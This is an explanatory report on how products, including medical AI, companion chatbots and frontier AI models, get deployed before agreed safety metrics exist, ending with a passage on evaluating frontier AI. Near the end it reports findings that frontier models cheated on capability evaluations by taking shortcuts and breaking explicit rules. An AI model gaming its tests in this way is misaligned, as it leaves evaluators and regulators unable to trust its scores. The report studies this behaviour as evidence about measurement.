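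For two years, the FDA has been asking for advice on how to evaluate medical AI. Its advisers discussed generative AI in November 2024 but did not vote on specific recommendations. In a 2025 consultation, the agency noted that companies mostly test AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave in real use, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. When its advisers met again in November 2025, experts warned them that people were turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support.

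In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It suggests assessing these devices somewhat like doctors, with exams, then supervised practice, then continued checks. The exams would cover ten areas, such as whether a device recognises an emergency, stays within its purpose, indicates uncertainty and gives consistent answers to reworded questions. Missing an emergency and sending everyone to hospital would both count as failures. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposal in detail.

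A company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. It might run the device alongside doctors without showing them its answers, test it with actors playing patients, or run a full clinical trial if the risk justified one. For questions with no single correct answer, the standard could be a clinician panel's consensus or the median clinician's performance.

These are ideas for measures, and none has a passing score. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA does not discuss how companies should set their acceptance criteria, a question that arguably comes before choosing tests. The agency also asks the public how large the studies should be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that the FDA's paper does not match levels of risk to levels of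 evidence, and that formal policy may be months or years away.

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if the maker monitors it closely after sale. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance and would gain from a lighter process, calls this the most important idea in the paper. Lenz is more sceptical, because the agency has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

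*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and companies. Provider groups want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). A test that satisfies developers and the FDA might still not satisfy the doctors who would use the product.

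The FDA could grant a first authorisation before any of this is settled. Covington notes that in 2020 the agency began approving plans for future software changes, years before it had guidance on them. Several companies are trying to be the first to get authorisation for software that drafts radiology reports. One of them, Harrison.ai, announced in late November 2026 that the FDA had given its software breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers and a faster review but does not permit sale.

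### Note-taking AI and health chatbots

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. US companies generally sell them as administrative tools, and they have spread quickly. All 43 large US health systems in a late 2024 survey had begun adopting them. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, 7,260 doctors used a scribe in about 2.5 million visits over 63 weeks. The group estimated that this saved almost 16,000 hours, which is a little over 20 seconds a visit.

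Controlled studies find modest benefits. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

Two months of note-writing cannot show how often such errors hurt patients. If an AI scribe leaves out a drug allergy, the harm may come a year later, when a different doctor relies on the note, and few people would trace it to the software.

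The boundary is different in England, where the health service said in 2025 that AI scribes that summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices. Two months later it warned that hospitals and surgeries were already using products that did not comply. A rule that requires evidence cannot slow deployment much if buyers do not check for that evidence.

A chatbot's good test results have proved a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. In a study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than a control group who used their normal methods, such as a search engine. Many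 gave the chatbot too little information or did not follow its better suggestions. A developer who had tested only the model would have missed this problem, though the models were from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions.

A 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, had more favourable results. The 210 participants, all adults with mental health problems, either used the chatbot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent, clearly more than among those who waited. Some of that improvement may have come from simply receiving attention, and staff were monitoring the conversations for signs of danger. Neither trial was large enough to provide much evidence about rare disasters such as suicide.

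### Epic's sepsis predictor

Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, offered software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although it had no FDA clearance and there was little evidence for it besides the company's own figures. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside check, which compared the scores the software had calculated every 15 minutes with which patients developed sepsis across 38,455 stays at their hospital.

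The usual measure of such software is the AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the software raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total, but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Doctors often spotted sepsis without the software, so the hospital did not necessarily miss the cases that the software missed. But the software identified only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, 7 percent of those with sepsis.

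Epic replied that hospitals need to adjust the software to their own patients before using it, and it later released a new version that they could train on local data. The two sides had also defined the onset of sepsis differently. That can change the result a great deal, as another Michigan team showed in 2024 by changing which scores it counted:

| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| From the whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
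| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The software looked good partly because it picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The last row matters most to a patient, because an alert does little good once treatment has begun. An agreed metric would have had to specify when the prediction is made, as well as the measure and the threshold.

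In this case the lack of a required test almost certainly sped up deployment. The FDA said in 2022 that software raising alarms about conditions such as sepsis is a medical device, and in April 2024 it authorised a sepsis predictor made by Prenosis. By then hospitals had been using Epic's predictor for years. If Epic had needed to show a useful AUC at an outside hospital for predictions made before treatment, it would have had to improve the software first or sell it later.

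### Utah's pilots and the FDA's own exemption

Utah is letting AI prescribe without first agreeing on how safe it has to be. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

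This is a staged release in which the doctor's judgement stands in for a safety metric. If the doctor finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the state can use the formula for test driving to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 percent. If there are still none after 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. But a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 patients has a 5 percent chance of turning up in the first 500. The doctor could also miss a mistake by relying on the same incomplete answers as the AI. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, and both could miss that a patient is pregnant.

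The arrangement suits acne because most errors would be mild and reversible. Utah already lets another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Those drugs can do more damage than a skin cream, but a doctor has already judged them suitable for the patient. The stages in both pilots are set by how many cases doctors have checked, so somebody has to decide how many mistakes would be too many. Utah can waive only its own rules on who may prescribe, and its permission does not settle whether the software is a device under federal law.

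The FDA is trying a similar approach in a pilot called TEMPO, for devices that help manage chronic disease. Companies may request exemption from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. The FDA selected the first participant in July 2026. The four participants by late August included Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy to people with significant depression or anxiety, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

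The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Staying on TEMPO* that the agency had not defined in advance how much evidence a product needs to enter the pilot or how long an exemption lasts. The agency can withdraw an exemption if problems appear, and it expects companies to keep working towards an ordinary application. Early release could supply the evidence for a proper test, but only if somebody looks for the harms. For example, a therapy service's data could look reassuring because its most vulnerable users had stopped calling.

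### European software makers

The EU's 2017 device regulation moved most medical software into a higher risk class, so many makers that had certified their own products now need an outside certifier. The time to certify a device had doubled to between 13 and 18 months, according to industry figures in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (Svempe, 2024), a review of 34 papers.

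Some of that delay comes from missing metrics, on top of the costs and certifier shortages that affect all device makers. Software makers were unsure of the process because the EU had not published harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a product can meet to be presumed compliant with the law. They also struggled to use evidence from similar products in place of their own clinical trials, because this requires comparing the two products' algorithms, which companies keep secret. Svempe looked only for obstacles, so the review does not show whether the rules made patients safer.

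Svempe also writes that smaller companies might avoid certification by presenting their products as health and wellness tools, since the EU's highest court has held that a product not intended for medical purposes needs no certificate as a medical device. The review gives no count of companies that did this.

Regulatory uncertainty may also change who stays in the market. In *Stuck in translation*, Landers, Vayena and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people in Swiss digital health, including regulators, insurers and start-ups, what was holding back responsible products. Their answers suggested that uncertainty drives out the innovators who care most about complying. If so, unclear rules could delay the most careful companies and leave more of the market to less careful ones. This is the opinion of a small group, most of whom joined through personal referrals, but the effect is plausible and would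 not show up in approval times.

### Delayed or moved outside the rules

The US evidence suggests that missing metrics both slowed and sped up deployment. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on sale were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that many companies would stay there until the agency made its requirements clear. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Stern found that the first device of its kind waits about a third longer for approval, so the reluctance is reasonable. Companies that want to make medical claims are waiting for clearer requirements or, like UpDoc, designing their products around an existing test.

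The scale of the move is easy to exaggerate. ChatGPT is a general product and would have reached hundreds of millions of people under almost any plausible device rule, and doctors wanted AI scribes because they dislike paperwork. In the survey of 43 health systems, 77 percent named immature AI tools as a barrier to adoption, while 40 percent named regulatory uncertainty. Aidoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical.

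The lack of an agreed safety metric has probably delayed regulated products, but only briefly so far. Language models became good at medical exam questions around the start of 2023. A company that began then and needed two years for development, trials and an ordinary review could have had a product authorised in early 2025. On that assumption, the missing metric had caused less than two years of delay by December 2026, and some of that time would have gone on fixing models that were not yet reliable enough.

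The FDA's confidential files could help distinguish products that were delayed from those that companies moved into categories needing no clearance. Companies often consult the agency before applying, and those records would show who planned a medical claim, what evidence the agency asked for, and whether the company later sold a similar product as a wellness or administrative tool. A product was delayed if it disappeared for two years and returned with the same claim, and moved if it went on sale within months under a weaker one.

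There will be a cleaner test if the FDA sets acceptance criteria for one use, such as drafting radiology reports, before another, such as therapy. If applications rose only for the first, that would be good evidence that the missing metric had kept companies from applying. Their sales histories would then show whether they had been waiting or selling a similar product without clearance. TEMPO is a weaker test because it lifts the requirement for authorisation instead of specifying how to meet it.

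## Products sold widely before their harms could be measured

Health chatbots and AI scribes have been widely used for only a few years, so it is too early to know how well anyone will measure their harms. Industrial chemicals, metal-on-metal hip implants and e-cigarettes have longer histories, and companies sold each of them widely before there was good evidence of how harmful it was. Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, are a newer case whose outcome is not yet known.

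| Product | Why companies could sell it | How far it spread | What led to a correction | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemicals | The law let chemicals already on sale stay there | About 62,000 substances | A 2016 reform that made tests easier to require | Unfinished after 50 years |
| ASR hip implant | It resembled earlier implants | About 93,000 patients | Registries that tracked patients | 7 years |
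| E-cigarettes | US review did not apply at first | Millions of products | A demand for evidence from every maker | About 14 years to the first mass refusals |
| Character.AI's chatbots | The US required no approval | 21 million accounts | Lawsuits and public pressure | About 3 years to limits on minors |

### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over most industrial chemicals, such as solvents and the ingredients of plastics. When the agency began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already being sold, and the law let them stay on sale without new tests. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the EPA had since required tests for fewer than 200 of them and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

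Experts had agreed internationally on six basic measurements for a first check of a chemical's toxicity and what happens to it in the environment, but most high-volume chemicals still lacked a full set of public results. In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported at more than a million pounds a year. It found all six measurements for only about 7 percent and none for 43 percent.

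The EPA could require a test only if it first found that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was or might be substantial. If a solvent damaged the liver but nobody had checked, the agency could not cite a study pointing to liver damage, because that was the study it wanted the company to do. It could try to show that many people were exposed, but it had little information about exposure either.

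Even when the EPA could justify requiring tests, getting the results took years. GAO's 2013 testimony *Chemical Regulation* put the time to finish a test rule at three to five years, and companies then took another two to two and a half years to carry it out. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported that the EPA had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals since the law passed.

Companies had little reason to test chemicals voluntarily. If a test pointed to a substantial risk, the company had to tell the EPA immediately. If the test found no harm, the company gained little, because it could already sell the chemical.

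Asbestos shows that better data would not have solved everything. Its dangers were well known when the EPA banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, write that the decision effectively ended the agency's attempts to ban existing chemicals. (Their law firm advises chemical companies.)

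In 2016 Congress let the EPA order tests without first writing a rule. The EPA describes one type of order that still requires a finding of possible risk or substantial exposure. Another type is for getting data the agency needs for a risk evaluation. Two environmental groups, EDF and NWF (2023), argued in a court brief that it makes no sense to require a finding of risk before tests meant to evaluate risk.

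The reform has produced results slowly. By spring 2026 the EPA had finished evaluating 15 existing chemicals and issued final rules for five, and all five rules faced lawsuits. In September an appeals court struck down the rule on the solvent methylene chloride, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. The court held that the agency's analysis lacked substantial evidence, according to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026).

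Companies now wait much longer to start producing new chemicals. Before 2016 they could generally begin 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency objected. The EPA now has to reach a decision on each chemical, and Bergeson and Engler put the average review at 512 days, although the law allows no more than 180. Decisions have fallen from more than 700 a year to 185. Staff shortages explain some of this, since GAO found in 2023 that the agency was struggling to recruit enough people. But poor data can also keep a new chemical off the market, even if it is safer than an old one that the same law allows to stay on sale despite equally poor data.

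### Metal-on-metal hip implants

Surgeons judge an artificial hip largely by its revision rate, the share of patients who need another operation to replace it. NICE, the body that advises Britain's health service on treatments, set a benchmark of no more than 10 percent after ten years, often read as 1 percent a year. So hips had a measure and a threshold, but it took years of use to find out whether a new design met that threshold.

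In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced the ASR, an artificial hip with a metal ball and socket. One version resurfaced the patient's own joint and the other replaced the whole hip. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014), in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, explain that both went on sale in Europe because they were similar to implants already in use. The FDA never approved the resurfacing version, but it cleared the total hip through the 510(k) route that most medical AI now uses. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced that clearance back through 95 earlier devices. Each change from one device to the next may have been small, but together such changes can produce a very different implant.

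The metal surfaces wore against each other and released particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Australia's national registry, which records hip operations and later revisions, reported a high revision rate in 2007. DePuy first advised surgeons to change how they positioned the implant. It withdrew the ASR in Australia at the end of 2009 and worldwide in August 2010, by which time about 93,000 patients had received one, according to *What is happening with hip replacement?*

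The table combines figures from Wienroth and colleagues, *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* and the Parliament of Australia.

| Data | ASR hips revised | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| British registry, resurfacing, 3 years | 7.5% | About 3% under the NICE benchmark |
| Australian registry, resurfacing, 5 years | 10.9% | 4% for other resurfacing implants |
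| British data behind the recall, total hip, 5 years | About 13% | About 5% under the NICE benchmark |

According to RAPS, doctors writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. Based on the Australian figures, a trial with about 225 patients in each group would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference after five years. If it had started in 2003, its results would have come in 2008 at the earliest, a year after the registry's first warning. Early sale therefore exposed tens of thousands of patients to the risk instead of a few hundred, but it did not delay the evidence.

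The registry succeeded where European hospitals had failed with stents because it linked each implant to the patient's outcome. But it could not undo the operations already performed. *Outcomes After Metal-on-metal Hip Revision Surgery Depend on the Reason for Failure* estimates that surgeons implanted about 1.5 million large metal-on-metal hips of all makes, and that at least 80 percent were still in place when the paper was published.

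In 2001, before the ASR went on sale, the FDA's advisers said there was too little information to set standards for metal-on-metal hips. These hips still made up 35 percent of US hip replacements in 2009, according to the University of Bristol's *Latest data confirms high failure rates for metal-on-metal hip replacements* (2012). The FDA waited until May 2011 to order manufacturers to study hips already on sale, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

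The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) finally gave makers of metal-on-metal total hips 90 days to apply for full approval. No FDA-approved hips of this kind have been on the US market since that deadline. The agency moved the burden of proof to manufacturers even though it still could not say what level of metal in a patient's blood was dangerous.

### E-cigarettes

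E-cigarettes reached the US around 2007, and by 2019 more than a quarter of high school students said they had used one in the past month. Nobody knew whether e-cigarettes would do more good by helping adults stop smoking than harm by addicting teenagers to nicotine.

Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009. Makers of new products have to show that selling them is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", as Courthouse News explains. But the FDA did not extend its rules to e-cigarettes until 2016, and it let existing products stay on sale while companies prepared applications. Those applications were due in 2020, when the agency began regulating millions of e-cigarettes and other tobacco products already on the market, according to GAO's *Tobacco Products* (2026).

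By September 2021 the FDA had refused applications for more than 900,000 flavoured products. Because sweet flavours attract teenagers, it wanted evidence that they helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes did. In the refusals that reached the Supreme Court, the agency cited the lack of a randomised trial, a long-term study of users or other reliable evidence, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. For years the lack of such studies had not kept flavoured e-cigarettes off the market. Once the FDA enforced its standard, it became a reason to remove products that people were already using. (Many shops went on selling unauthorised e-cigarettes anyway.)

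Vape manufacturers complained that the FDA had changed its evidence requirements after they applied. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lower court's ruling in their favour, though the justices disagreed about how settled the standard had been. Samuel Alito suggested that the agency had been "feeling its way toward a final stance", while Sonia Sotomayor thought it had reasonably allowed companies some flexibility (Howe, 2025, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*).

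The standard shifted again in May 2026, when the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time. In a three-month study by their maker, Glas, many smokers switched completely, but the fruit flavours did not work significantly better than tobacco flavour. Menthol products from Juul and NJOY had previously met that test. The FDA said Glas did not need to meet the test because young people were unlikely to use a device that has to be unlocked (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*).

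In August a US appeals court overturned the FDA's refusals to authorise more than 1.2 million flavoured vapes. It ruled that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). A metric introduced after products are on sale can take them off the market, but companies with sales to protect have good reason to fight it in court.

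### Companion chatbots

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Users could create characters and talk to them for as long as they liked. No US regulator had to approve the product, and no accepted test measured how often long, emotional conversations with a chatbot harm children.

In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide, and other families later sued too. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, as well as investigations by US states and foreign regulators. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the families' cases, so those claims never went to trial.

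Character.ai stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December it selected a buyer that had bid more than $32 million for the platform, including $24.7 million in cash. The service is to keep running, but accounts belonging to under-18s will not transfer to the buyer, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

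Neither a settlement nor a bankruptcy establishes that the chatbots caused a death. The bankruptcy does not show that the lawsuits ruined the company, since high running costs can also make a business fail.

Counting suicides among users would not settle whether a companion chatbot raises the risk of suicide. Suppose a million teenagers use one, and 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 100 users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 10 percent, the expected number would be 110, but chance alone often moves such a count by 10 in either direction. Transcripts can show that a chatbot gave a distressed child a terrible answer, but to estimate how many children it harms or helps overall, researchers would need to compare users with similar children who do not use it.

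Character.AI restricted minors without such an estimate. The correction came sooner than it did for hip implants or e-cigarettes, but other companies cannot learn from it which features are dangerous or what a safer chatbot for teenagers would look like.

### Why these cases are not a fair sample

People remember these products because something went wrong. Mobile phones also spread before there was an agreed safety limit, but the main fear about them, that they cause brain cancer, has not been confirmed. Handheld phones went on sale in the early 1980s, but the US did not limit how much radio energy they could deposit in a user's body until 1996, when around 40 million Americans had mobile subscriptions. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization by Karipidis and colleagues found that phone use was not associated with brain cancer, even after ten years or more. Phones do cause deaths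 by distracting drivers, but a radiation test would not have prevented them.

The ASR seems to have been unusual among hip implants. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers 2,118 hip devices that the FDA allowed onto the market between 1976 and 2020, mostly because they were similar to earlier ones. Companies recalled 246 of them (11.6 percent), but only 34 (1.6 percent) for problems with the implant's design.

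Those figures could understate the harm, because a poor implant can leave the market without a recall. They also count a device that surgeons used in 50 patients the same as one they used in 50,000. And an implant's problems may be confined to some patients. The Birmingham hip, an earlier metal-on-metal design, needed only one revision among 440 implants in a study that followed them for an average of 3.3 years. In 2015 its maker withdrew some versions because smaller sizes had missed the NICE benchmark in groups such as women, according to *Has Metal-On-Metal Resurfacing Been a Cost-Effective Intervention for Health Care Providers?*

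A fair sample would start with every product of a certain type released in a given period, chosen before anyone knew how each one turned out. Researchers would record which products had an agreed metric at release, follow them all for the same length of time, and count benefits as well as harms. They would also include products that companies held back or abandoned. Without such a sample, the four histories can show how a missing metric lets a harmful product spread, but not how often that happens.

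### Whether early sale delayed the metric

Companies could sell older chemicals without six basic measurements that were available, and this almost certainly sped up deployment. From 1998 the EPA persuaded companies to volunteer data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals, but by 2005 the industry had still not agreed to provide it for 300 of those on the original list. In 2007 the EU instead required companies to register most chemicals they make or import in amounts of at least one tonne a year, with more data for larger amounts. Bergeson and Engler say that companies now often prefer to launch new chemicals in the EU, even though it demands more testing up front. One possible reason is that unpredictable requirements deter companies more than demanding ones.

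Selling e-cigarettes early probably delayed some of the evidence about them too. The Glas study took three months, and other companies could have run something similar years earlier. Several did once they needed such a study to keep their products on the market. But a three-month study cannot show whether e-cigarettes cause lung disease after 30 years, and no rule could have produced that answer quickly.

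The delay is harder to judge for companion chatbots because they are so new. The four-week trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot shows that short controlled studies of conversational AI are possible, although a study of vulnerable teenagers would need close supervision. Character.AI already had its users' conversations and could have worked with outside researchers, but it did not need their results to keep operating. Tesla was in a similar position with the driving data from its driver-assistance software.

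## How well current tests measure the safety of frontier AI

Researchers can measure many of a frontier AI model's abilities and faults, but no existing evaluation is accurate and trusted enough to settle whether a model is safe to release. They are still working out what a good test would be. For old chemicals and flavoured e-cigarettes, by contrast, researchers knew how to test the products years before companies did so.

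An evaluation of a frontier model should measure what it claims to, give repeatable results, predict behaviour in real use and have an acceptance threshold that somebody can justify. The breath test that police give drivers meets these standards. It measures alcohol and little else, and a second reading a few minutes later gives almost the same number. In the 1960s, researchers compared drivers who had crashed with drivers who had not and established that those with higher readings cause more crashes. Legislators could use that evidence to set a limit, so an officer knows what to do with the result.

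### What the tests actually measure

Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues published a review of 445 benchmarks. Many did not clearly define the ability they were supposed to measure. A benchmark of "reasoning", for example, might consist of puzzles that a model can solve by remembering similar ones. Only 16 percent of the benchmark studies used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell a real difference from luck.

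*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly rose with models' general ability. For example, a more capable model gives better answers to questions about ethics because it understands them better, but its answers are weak evidence of how it will act. A company could therefore report progress on such a benchmark just by making its model more capable.

The format of a test can also hide a dangerous improvement. The Virology Capabilities Test requires models to identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and its o3 model scored 59 percent, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. O3 scored 44 percent on that version and o1 scored 35. Anyone who had only OpenAI's report would have concluded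 that the new model was no better at virology.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three companies' reports on chemical and biological tests against a reporting standard called STREAM. The standard lists what an outside expert needs to know to interpret a result, such as the number of questions, how the company graded the answers and how well human experts did. Two analysts rated most of the tests independently, resolved their differences in a meeting and sent the ratings to the companies for comment.

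OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described how its testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or named a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities. The last omission matters most for a release decision, because outsiders cannot tell what result would have counted as a fail.

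These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, but the companies wrote them before STREAM existed, so reporting may have improved since. Better reporting would help outsiders judge how good a test is, but it would not by itself improve the test.

### Why tests run out of hard tasks

A dangerous-capability test is most informative when the model does badly. If a model is much worse than biologists at fixing laboratory procedures, it would probably be little help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Once it beats the biologists, the test no longer offers that reassurance, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because making a pathogen takes more than answering questions. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

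METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has had the same difficulty with its best-known measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

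P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If h is two hours and b is 1, it has a 67 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can do, and the model usually works several times faster than a person. The 50 percent is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

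*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In January it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people over eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

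Harder tasks cost more to make. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. If two people attempt each one, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work, which would easily cost more than $1 million. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, METR would soon need 320-hour tasks. At the same hourly rate, these would cost over $10 million, and each person would spend eight working weeks on a single task.

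METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI may soon be able to write useful tests, though, since METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this kind of work, and a year ago models were clearly below it.

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can mark. In earlier work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. The November report therefore includes tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, at which models were worse than people. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends there to remain difficult to establish. This seriously limits safety testing, because much of what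 people fear from AI, such as a long fraud or an AI that runs its own research programme, cannot be scored against a list of correct answers.

### How far results can be repeated

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, moving from the lower bound to the upper would take more than a year. If a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, the developer could cite the 12-hour estimate to argue that the model was exempt, and a critic could cite the 66-hour upper bound from the same test to argue that it might not be.

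METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons are growing is much more robust than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress. METR's figures are therefore better for showing how quickly AI is improving than for deciding whether a particular model has passed a given threshold.

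Equal jumps in time horizon may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has constant units like a thermometer's. Unequal units are a bigger problem for forecasting than for release decisions. A release rule can work without equal units if the measure ranks models correctly and someone has worked out which ranks are dangerous.

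Cheating makes scores harder to compare. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models have to find strings of text hidden in a simulated computer system. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried shortcuts or broke explicit rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An agent can also find the solution somewhere it was not supposed to look, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls solution contamination.

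Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 15 of those 60. It scores 60 if the testers accept the cheats and 45 if they count them as failures. The true figure could be anywhere between 45 and 60, because the model might have solved some of the 15 without cheating. Two laboratories with identical results could publish different scores, which is why NIST wants evaluators to agree on methods for finding and preventing cheating.

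### From test scores to real use

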